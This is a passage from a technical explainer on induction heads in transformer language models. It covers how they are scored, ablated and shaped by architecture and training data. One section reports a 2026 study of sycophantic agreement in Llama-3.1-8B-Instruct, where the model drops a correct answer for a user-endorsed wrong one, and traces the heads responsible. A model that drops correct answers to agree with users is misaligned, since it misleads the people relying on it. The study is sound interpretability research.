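| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | 0.0007 |

All of these are far below the scores of clear induction heads, so the chance level rarely causes trouble except in very short sequences. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models with contexts as short as four tokens, which fit only two tokens and their repetition. A head that spreads its attention evenly then scores 0.29.

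Scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as an induction head. Fittschen and colleagues require a score above 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, which is about 20 heads in the largest model they studied and one in the smallest. A percentage cutoff selects some heads even if a model has no induction heads. Because Fittschen and colleagues used a fixed threshold, they could report that a model trained only on strings of brackets had none.

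A fixed threshold works only if researchers calculate the score in the same way, and some results are hard to reconcile. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. For the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 across heads, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which would put most heads above 0.3. That mean is also hard to square with how heads in Llama-3.1-8B treat ordinary text, where they give about 0.71 of their attention to the first token. If they did about the same in the prefix-matching test, only about 0.29 would remain, too little for a mean of 0.34. Bajaj and colleagues used common words instead of tokens from the whole vocabulary, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Their calculation may differ from their published formula. Their ranking of the heads could still be right, and their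 ablations depend only on that ranking.

### What the score leaves out

The prefix-matching score is an average of entries in A, so it doesn't measure what the head writes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, therefore checked separately what the model's two candidate induction heads wrote. Both ranked in the top five heads by attention score and in the top 20 by contribution to predicting the next token. On the same repeated sequences, the output of some heads of another type counted against the correct token.

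*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers more direct evidence that this omission matters. It traced which training examples cause induction heads to form, using a measure of the whole head's behaviour. The method worked less well with a prefix-matching score based on attention alone instead.

Crosbie and Shutova nevertheless argue that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that high prefix-matching scores were specific to induction heads, while less relevant heads also tended to copy. This is a reasonable case for prefix matching if a study can use only one score. But they also call the score a proxy and say that confirming an induction head requires examining its mechanism.

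The score also doesn't measure whether the model relies on the head, because it uses only the attention pattern, not the model's predictions. If several heads attend to the same token and copy it, each can score close to 1 even though removing any one of them would barely change the output.

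## The copying score: measuring what the head writes

The copying score measures how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it both does this and performs prefix matching. They calculated the score by running each model on random tokens. In small models, they also compared it with a statistic calculated from the weights.

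### From a head's output to logits

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can multiply the unembedding matrix W_U by one head's output to see how much that head directly changes each token's logit. They call this direct logit attribution. It leaves out any effect the head has through later heads and MLPs.

The calculation also works for a single source position. If u_y is the row of W_U for token y, then the contribution of position j to the logit of y, through a head at position i, is

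A(i,j) × (u_y · W_OV x_j)

The attention pattern supplies only the first factor. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a text when the correct answer is the name "Yuki". One head puts 0.30 of its attention on the phrase but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The other puts only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to that logit.

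Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Olsson and colleagues first subtract the average change. A head that raises every logit by 5 then has an effect of zero.

### Scoring a head on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues calculated the copying score as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens in the same way as for prefix matching.
2. Run the model and record what the head adds to the residual stream.
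3. Multiply this by the unembedding matrix to get the change in each logit.
4. Subtract the mean change, then set all negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU).
5. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sample.
6. Rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 examples.

Suppose the sample contains five tokens, which make up the whole vocabulary, and the head attends only to "oar". The changes in this table are invented.

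| Token | Change in logit | After subtracting the mean (2) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fig | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| oar | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| hex | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| pod | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| yam | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The attended token's share of the increase is 4/5 = 0.8. If shares run from 0 to 1, rescaling them to run from −1 to 1 gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

Olsson and colleagues say the ratio ranges from 0 (the head raises only other tokens) to 0.5 (it raises only the attended one), but a share as they describe it can reach 1. Either the 0.5 is a slip or their calculation differed from the description. For instance, the ratio would stop at 0.5 if the denominator counted the attended token twice. The example above would then give 4/9 = 0.44, which rescales to 0.78. Both versions of the score give −1 and 1 at the extremes but differ in between, so it is hard to convert a published score back into a share.

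The score measures the attended token's share of the increase, not the size of the increase. A head that raises only the attended token gets the same score whether it raises it by 0.01 or by 10. The sequence also contains no deliberate repetition, so an induction head usually has nothing to match. The test therefore measures what the head writes for whichever tokens it attends to, not what it writes during induction.

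A negative score is not enough to show that a head suppresses the token it attends to, although some heads do. If the head lowered the logit of "oar" by 6 and left the rest unchanged, its score would be −1. The score would also be −1 if the head raised only "fig" and had no effect on "oar", because the ReLU discards the difference. With 25 tokens, a head whose effects were unrelated to where it attends would give the attended token about 1/25 of the increase, for a score of −0.92 (or −0.85 with the other denominator).

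### A statistic from the weights

Olsson and colleagues summarised each head's OV table, M = W_U W_OV W_E, with the ratio

(sum of the eigenvalues of M) / (sum of their absolute values)

This ratio runs from −1, when all the eigenvalues are negative, to 1, when all are positive. A head with eigenvalues 3, 2 and −1 scores 4/6 = 0.67. Large eigenvalues count for more, so the ratio does not strictly measure the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive, although Olsson and colleagues describe it that way. With eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1, the ratio is 7/13 = 0.54 even though three of the four are negative.

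The reordering of factors that simplifies the trace of W also makes the eigenvalues of M easier to calculate. In a model with 768 dimensions and 12 heads, each head reduces the information it moves to a vector of 64 numbers, so a 64 × 64 matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M.

An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of the eigenvector roughly as a set of tokens that raise one another's logits, such as the capitalized and lowercase versions of a word. Most eigenvectors also have negative entries, so there may be two sets, such as singular and plural words, whose tokens raise the logits of their own set and lower those of the other. A random matrix should have about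 as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a strong bias towards positive values is unlikely to arise by chance.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens and the OV table is:

| | Attending to "fig" | Attending to "oar" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of "fig" | +4 | +3 |
| Change in logit of "oar" | −2 | −1 |

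The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the statistic is at its maximum of 1. But when the head attends to "oar", it lowers the logit of "oar" and raises that of "fig".

This can happen because the eigenvectors are not orthogonal (at right angles to each other). When a matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so if all the eigenvalues are positive, every token must raise its own logit. Here the eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (3, −2), which are only about 11 degrees apart, so positive eigenvalues don't guarantee this. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries still have the same sum, in this case 3, so the two tokens raise their own logits by 1.5 on average. This is what Elhage and colleagues mean by "copying on average".

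Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as the diagonal entries, or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These also suggested that the heads were copying, but the researchers weren't sure that any of them fully captured the idea of copying. In slightly larger models, for instance, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms, but don't copy individual tokens.

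Another problem in models with MLPs is that M starts from the raw token embeddings, which may differ from what the head reads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a modified table for "successor heads", which make the next item in a series more likely, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". This table applies the model's first MLP to the embeddings before applying the OV circuit.

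In small attention-only models, the copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue statistic, which is good evidence that the score measures a property of the OV circuit and not an accident of the random tokens. But both measures follow the direct path, so their agreement cannot show whether that path is the one that matters. In these models the direct path almost has to be the one that matters, because Olsson and colleagues found that the induction heads form in the last layer, with no later heads or MLPs to change what they write. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, so later layers could change what they write.

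### Many heads copy

Copying is too common to identify induction heads. Using the eigenvalue test, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model as copying, and none of those is an induction head.

The two properties together are much more specific to induction heads. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were for matching and for copying, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high. This was a real test of their account. They considered whether it was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but strong composition does not require positive eigenvalues in the matching term and has no bearing on the OV circuit.

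Across the larger set of models, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially those that matched most strongly. The pattern was less clear in the full-size models than in the small ones.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues examined three induction heads in their largest model, which has 40 layers, to see whether heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract work.

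| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head behaves like the heads in small models. When the opening of *Harry Potter* repeats, it attends to the earlier copy and predicts the same words.

Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers from earlier lines of the same type. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but were of a different type.

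The translation head has the second-highest prefix-matching score of the three but by far the lowest copying score. Olsson and colleagues showed the model one sentence in English, French and German. As the model read the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that should come next in meaning, moving out of sequence where the languages differ in word order. Overall, its direct effects on the logits favored the correct words, but it did not always directly raise the logit of the translation, even when it attended to the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further.

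A score of 0.20 is still well above chance. It means that 43% to 60% of the increase went to the attended token, depending on how the researchers calculated the ratio, compared with 4% for a head that writes at random. So the head copies random tokens to some extent, but its low score relative to the other two could mean that it mostly writes something else.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* studied the heads in Llama-2-7b that copy whole words. It took these heads' outputs on a prompt translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. The heads had apparently written the word's meaning in a form that did not depend on the language, leaving the rest of the model to turn it into a Chinese token, and direct logit attribution could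 easily miss such an output.

Anthropic's translation head may work similarly, but it is probably a different kind of head. The whole-word heads' attention to the next random token reached only about 0.20 on a measure similar to the prefix-matching score.

Olsson and colleagues list the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in the text. If it is in layer 26, the translation head, which has weak direct effects, is the only early head of the three, as expected if early heads depend more on later layers. If it is in layer 8, it has almost as many layers after it as the translation head does and still scores 0.69, so depth alone would not explain the translation head's low score.

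### When the direct path misleads

Direct logit attribution can miss a head that affects the output through later layers. For example, *InversionView* (2024) examined the heads that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two names should complete a sentence. In most cases, projecting these heads' outputs onto the vocabulary did not reveal the expected information. The projection worked better for upper-layer heads in a fact-recall task, because those heads contribute to the output directly.

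The method can also attribute to a head an effect that later layers cancel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six of the eight third-layer heads read the output of one first-layer head and write the negative of it. This typically removes about 91% of that output.

Direct logit attribution nevertheless suggested that the first-layer head contributed to some of the model's predictions. For example, the model completed "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the head appeared to favor "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, it appeared to favor "bottom" just as much, so this effect did not depend on the prompt. Four other heads had large direct effects that changed a great deal under the same test. This is one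 head in one small model, but a copying score for a head like this would have the same problem.

Gema and colleagues give a better idea of how useful direct effects are in larger models. They ranked heads by how much they directly raised the logit of the correct answer when attending to the relevant passage in a long text. For comparison, they also ranked heads by attention to the passage alone, using an otherwise identical calculation. They then disabled the top 50 heads in each ranking by fixing their queries at an average value.

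In Qwen3-8B, disabling the heads ranked highest by direct effects reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling those ranked highest by attention reduced it to 0.148. Direct effects also gave the better ranking in two of the other five models, and the two rankings did about equally well in another two. Attention gave the better ranking in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the top 20 heads by attention reduced overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by direct effects.

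Measuring what heads write therefore helped in some models but not all, and it was more reliable for groups of heads than for individual ones. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads in Qwen3-8B by activation patching, which includes effects through later layers, only 2 of the top 10 were also in the top 10 by direct effect. Ablation also includes effects through later layers, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses it to check whether heads with the right attention pattern promote the right token.

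### Using both criteria together

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used both criteria to rule out induction heads as an explanation for sycophantic agreement, where a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer after the user endorses it. They patched the outputs of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found ten "opinion heads" in the first half of the network that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt.

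Induction heads were an obvious candidate explanation because the user's message contained a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply began "I believe the answer is (". An ordinary induction head would find the earlier copy of this phrase and promote "B".

Chen and colleagues therefore scored all 1,024 heads on 30 sequences of 50 random tokens, each shown twice after a start token. They used the standard prefix-matching score but a different copying score from Olsson and colleagues. They measured how much each head directly promoted the correct next token, compared with its effect on 512 random tokens from outside the sequence. The score is in standard deviations, and zero means the head favored the correct token no more than a random one. Because the sequence repeats, this test measures copying when induction heads have earlier tokens to match.

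A head counted as an induction head if it was above the 95th percentile on both scores. Only 7 of the 1,024 heads met this criterion, and none of the ten opinion heads did.

These cutoffs are relative, so about 51 heads pass each one regardless of how well they match or copy. If the scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. Seven did, but about 44 of the 51 strongest prefix-matching heads fell below the copying cutoff. Some of the heads that Chen and colleagues excluded may do induction through later layers, which a direct copying score would not detect.

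The same weakness affects the result for the opinion heads. All ten had copying scores close to zero, but Chen and colleagues argue that these heads write a signal that later layers must turn into an answer. If so, the heads should have little direct effect on the logits whether or not they find the opinion by induction. Their prefix-matching scores are better evidence against induction, since those scores weren't high either and don't depend on what the heads write.

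An experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing than either score. They replaced the stated answer with a description that shared no content words with it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, even though there was no answer token left to copy.

The opinion heads also had large causal effects despite failing both criteria. The researchers took examples in which the model always adopted the user's wrong answer, then replaced the outputs of the four most influential opinion heads with their outputs on a prompt without an opinion. After this change, the model adopted the user's wrong answer in only 13.5% of cases.

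## Removing induction heads from small models

The prefix-matching and copying scores measure what a head does on random tokens. To test whether models rely on these heads for ordinary text, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much in-context learning remained. They also changed the architecture of some models so that induction heads could form more easily. Two studies from 2026 changed the training data instead, which made induction heads form earlier, later or hardly at all.

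### The models and the in-context learning score

The 34 models that Olsson and colleagues studied include:

- Twelve small models with one to six layers, six with MLPs and six without. Each layer has 12 heads.
- Versions of the small models trained only on books, to check that the results did not depend on the dataset.
- Six full-scale models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.
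- One- and two-layer models with a modified attention mechanism called smeared keys, along with ordinary models for comparison.

The researchers trained the small models on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each. They repeated the ablations throughout training and report more than 50,000 in total. The six models, with one to six layers, have 252 heads between them, so removing each head in each snapshot takes 50,400 runs. Each run measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens.

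The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over these texts. The loss at a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means more in-context learning, so it is simpler to give only the size, 0.4 nats. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4) at the later position.

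Olsson and colleagues chose the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the score leaves out whatever a model gains from the first 50 tokens. After training, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4, although the larger model predicts better at every position. Most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so the score misses most of the difference between small and large models.

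### When induction heads appear

The in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window and stayed there. High prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues call this the "phase change". They generally place it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, but give 1 to 3 billion for the small models. In large models, it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. It also produces a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which is unusual because that curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't visibly change it.

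The changes on individual tokens fit the induction account. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would predict "Dursley" because it had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the rise. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models, which have only 14 or 15 snapshots each. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, and each model had only one training run, so the 34 models are not independent tests.

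The flat score after the phase change also does not prove that the same mechanism remains responsible. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so a further gain of 0.4 nats probably becomes harder. Models may need additional mechanisms later in training to maintain that gain.

### Two ways to remove a head

Ablation tests the causal claim more directly. Olsson and colleagues describe two versions, both of which set a head's output to zero.

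Full ablation works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text, replacing the chosen head's output with zeros.
2. Let all later layers compute their results from the altered residual stream, including their attention patterns.
3. Compare the loss at each token with the intact model's.

Pattern-preserving ablation needs two runs:

1. Run the intact model, save every attention pattern and discard the logits.
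2. Run the model again on the same text, replacing the chosen head's output with zeros.
3. During this second run, force every head to use the pattern saved from the first.
4. Compare the loss at each token with the intact model's.

In the second method, removing a head can change what later heads copy but not where they attend. Like Elhage and colleagues' test with fixed patterns, the method therefore leaves out Q- and K-composition, even though the induction circuit depends on K-composition.

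The table shows both methods applied to the six-token model from the earlier worked example, assuming that the previous-token head has no direct effect on the logits.

| Head removed | Rise in the logit of "ley", full ablation | Rise in the logit of "ley", pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| Previous-token head | 0.03 | 4.73 |
| Induction head | 0 | 0 |

Pattern-preserving ablation makes the previous-token head look useless, even though the induction circuit fails without it. The method reuses attention patterns saved before the head was removed, and those patterns already reflect the head's influence on later heads. A small effect under this method is therefore poor evidence that an early head is unimportant.

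The omission matters less for induction heads. In the attention-only models, they form in the last layer, so they have no later heads to affect and the two methods give the same result. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. The main results use pattern-preserving ablation, so they leave out any effect these heads have on attention in the last layer.

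### Why MLPs make ablation harder to interpret

Pattern-preserving ablation suits attention-only models because it comes close to splitting the output into separate contributions. With the attention patterns fixed, the logits of a two-layer model are a sum, apart from the final layer normalisation:

logits = direct path + paths through one head + paths through two heads

The direct path runs from the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding matrix. It depends only on the current token, so it cannot contribute to in-context learning. That must come entirely from paths through attention heads. Removing a head subtracts every path that includes it and leaves the others unchanged.

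The split is not quite exact, because layer normalisation rescales whatever remains after the subtraction, and a path through two heads counts towards the effect of both. However, Elhage and colleagues found that such paths mattered little in their two-layer model.

The loss is also not a linear function of the logits, so removing one head can understate its importance when another head does the same job. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the correct token by 5, and all six tokens in the vocabulary otherwise have equal logits. Removing one head increases the loss by only 0.03 nats, but removing both increases it by 1.79.

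MLPs add a further problem, because their output is not a linear function of what the heads write. Olsson and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong:

- Removing a head may shift the input to an MLP enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Ablation then overstates the head's importance.
- An MLP may use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one. Ablating each head separately then understates their importance.

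In-context learning could also come from attention heads and MLPs working together, in which case there may be no clear answer to how much the heads contribute.

### What the ablations showed

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, nearly all in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads.

For most other heads, removing the head made the in-context learning score larger. Olsson and colleagues explain that models can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text has more to contribute. For example, suppose removing a head increases the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 nats and at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. The model is worse at both positions, but its in-context learning score grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

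The odd finding that zeroing most of the other heads raised the score strengthens the main result in one respect. If zeroing every head had lowered the score, the losses from removing induction heads might only reflect general damage to the model.

The experiments removed one head at a time, so they did not directly measure what a model with several induction heads could do without any of them. The conclusion that these heads supply nearly all in-context learning relies on the close-to-additive structure of attention-only models. That structure is a good reason to trust the conclusion for those models and to be more cautious about models with MLPs.

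Olsson and colleagues also compared the effect of each ablation with that of the phase change. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change and scaled this vector of changes to unit length. They then took its dot product with the vector of loss changes caused by removing a head. A negative dot product means removing the head partly reverses the phase change.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the scaled changes in loss over the phase change are −0.8 for the end of "The Dursleys" and +0.6 for "Potter" after "Mrs". If removing a head changes these losses by +0.4 and −0.3, the dot product is (−0.8 × 0.4) + (0.6 × −0.3) = −0.5. Without the head, the model is worse at repeating "Dursleys" but also less likely to make the mistake about Mrs Potter.

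The measured value was negative for induction heads. This measure is useful because it accounts for which predictions change. A head could affect the in-context learning score for unrelated reasons, but it would be surprising if removing it also happened to reverse the phase change token by token.

### Exceptions

Olsson and colleagues list several results that they could not explain:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, one head developed in the second half of training and was not an induction head. Removing it nevertheless had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.
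- In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the ablation results had much less pronounced peaks than in any other model.
- In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores.

Two exceptions matter most for judging the scores. One head mattered despite failing the criteria for an induction head, and another met the criteria but did not have the expected effect. The twelve small models have 504 heads in total, so with only two conspicuous exceptions, the scores seem to be a good guide. But both exceptions occurred in six-layer models, the deepest that the researchers ablated, and they may not be as rare in models with 40 layers.

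The heads with negative copying scores would count as induction heads based on their attention patterns alone. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate any full-scale models, so they could not test what these heads contribute.

### How the evidence changes with model size

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning separately from their evidence that these heads account for most of it. The table gives the grade for the strongest argument in each case.

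| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the bottom row, only the attention-only models have strong grades. For models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations only suggestive about whether induction heads are the main mechanism.

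"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" omits ablations of its full-scale models because they would take too much computation. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads, compared with 32 in the 13-million-parameter model, and each run takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation. Ablating every head once would therefore take about 50,000 times as much. Other researchers later ablated selected heads in larger models.

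For their own large models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on the resemblance to small ones. The score rose by about the same amount, and induction heads appeared at the same time. They ask why none of their measurements showed a change if a different mechanism took over in larger models. One plausible answer, which they also give, is that larger models have room for more kinds of cooperation between heads. If these all develop during the phase change, induction heads could account for a smaller share of in-context learning while the timing stays the same.

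### Smeared keys

A one-layer model cannot normally build the two-head induction circuit, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

k′_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j and k′_j is the "smeared" key that replaces it. Each head has its own α, learned in training, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head works normally. When it is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

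In the earlier sequence "Mr D urs ley saw Mr D urs", suppose that the query for "urs" scores 10 against the key for "urs" and 0 against the key for "ley". With σ(α) = 0.2, the smeared key at "ley" is 0.2 times the key for "ley" plus 0.8 times the key for "urs". The query at the second "urs" therefore gives "ley" a score of 8, the same as in the two-layer example. Smearing does not affect the values, so the head still copies "ley", and a single layer can now do induction.

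If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first set of predictions. The one-layer model gained the in-context learning that its ordinary counterpart lacked, and the two-layer model went through the phase change earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues mention a similar shift in larger models but present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models.

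This experiment is some evidence against the concern that the phase change might reflect a general ability to combine layers, because a one-layer model with smeared keys has no layers to combine and still showed the improvement. However, smearing gives every head access to the preceding token, which heads could use for something other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

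### Changing the training data

Researchers can also keep the architecture the same and change what the model learns from. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a two-layer, 3-million-parameter attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They gave certain tokens more or less weight in the training loss, aiming to control how strongly induction heads formed.

To choose the tokens, Wang and Murfet used a measure called susceptibility, which estimates how a head's role in the model's loss would respond if training gave slightly more weight to a particular token. The model had 16 heads, so each token had 16 susceptibilities. They combined these into one value (the second principal component), which was strongly negative for tokens that continued a repeated sequence. Rare biological terms, for instance, had such values from their second appearance onwards.

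The researchers then trained models with four different weights for tokens whose value was below −2. Tokens above 0 kept their normal weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. When tokens below −2 had a weight of 4, for example, a token with a value of −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained each version four times, with different random seeds.

| Weight on tokens that strongly continue a repeated sequence | Effect on induction heads |
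|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one formed, sometimes two |
| 2 | They formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores |
| 4 | They formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores, and there were often three |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, as expected if the two kinds of head develop as parts of one circuit.

The model with a weight of 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text, and its loss began to diverge from the normal model's at about the time induction heads usually form. This fits the idea that the heads matter, but Wang and Murfet did not report an in-context learning score. The models with weights of 2 and 4 also had higher losses than the normal model, despite their stronger induction heads. Presumably the extra emphasis on repetition made them worse at other predictions.

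The intervention was also imperfectly targeted, because the combined value separates repeated sequences from word endings and changing the weights affected both. In the model with a weight of 0, the heads also responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* removed or duplicated whole training samples in Pythia, a family of public language models with MLPs, using the four sizes from 14 million to 160 million parameters. It ranked the samples by their estimated influence on one induction head:

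influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the training loss on sample z, and f is a probe of how well the head does induction. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the head's weights, and H approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how much f would increase if training gave slightly more weight to z.

The probe measured how much the head directly raised the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences. It therefore depended on the whole head, and it worked better than a probe based on attention alone.

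For the smallest model, the researchers scored about a million samples from the period when the induction head formed and selected the top 100,000. Many of them contained highly repetitive LaTeX, XML or computer code, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Ignoring the selected samples in training delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

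The in-context learning score moved in the same direction as the strength of the induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* measured the score on Wikipedia text by comparing the 500th token with the average of the first 50, rather than with the 50th alone. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Olsson and colleagues, but the direction of the changes is still informative.

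Deleting samples only slowed the development of induction heads. The models eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores whichever samples the researchers had removed or duplicated. In another test, the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during part of training. In *Patterning*, induction heads almost never formed at a weight of 0, but Wang and Murfet suppressed strong repetition throughout training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* removed at most a tenth of the samples for a limited period, and because ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, the remaining samples were probably enough for the heads to form.

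*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes its results as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. This seems too strong, because the researchers intervened on the data, which trains the whole model. Repetitive text might strengthen induction heads and separately teach other parts of the model to use context. Induction heads and in-context learning would then rise together even if neither caused the other. In the smallest model, the selected samples did have roughly ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on other heads, but this comparison does not cover MLPs. The paper acknowledges that hidden common causes remain possible.

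Ablation avoids this problem because it changes one head without altering the rest of the model's trained weights. But it can miss heads that compensate for one another, and the largest Pythia model that the researchers retrained shows signs of this. In that model, which has 160 million parameters, some heads stopped doing induction under the data interventions and others seemed to take over. One head's prefix-matching score fell by 0.26. In the 14-million-parameter model, induction heads kept their roles, although some became stronger or weaker. These observations are preliminary, but they suggest that following or removing a single head becomes a less reliable test of the whole mechanism as models grow.

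## Replacing the pattern and patching the inputs

Ablating a head removes everything it writes, so a large effect shows that the head matters but not that its induction pattern is the reason. A head could match prefixes on random tokens but help with ordinary text mainly by attending elsewhere. To test the pattern itself, researchers at Redwood Research kept the head in place and replaced its attention pattern with one generated by a simple rule.

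### An ideal attention pattern

Adam Scherlis of Redwood described the test in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He and his colleagues studied two-layer attention-only transformers, which reliably formed induction heads, often just one, along with one previous-token head. For each head, they compared three losses:

- L_intact is the loss of the ordinary model.
- L_ablated is the loss without the head.
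- L_rule is the loss when the head is back in place but a rule determines its attention scores.

The rule recovers this share of the loss difference:

(L_ablated − L_rule) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

Suppose the loss is 3.50 nats normally, 3.70 without the head and 3.57 with the rule. Removing the head then adds 0.20 nats, and the rule recovers 0.13 of them, or 65%.

Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, the researchers used a rule that attends to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an exact earlier copy of the current token. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered a further 10%.

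Jain and Wallace searched for substitute attention weights separately for each text. Redwood's rule had to work for every text without any fitting, so the rule's success is more informative. About three quarters of the induction head's contribution came from attending where the description predicts. The rest could come from looser matches or from attention unrelated to induction.

Crosbie and Shutova later tried the converse in larger models, blocking only the induction pattern in selected heads. This did about as much damage as removing the heads entirely.

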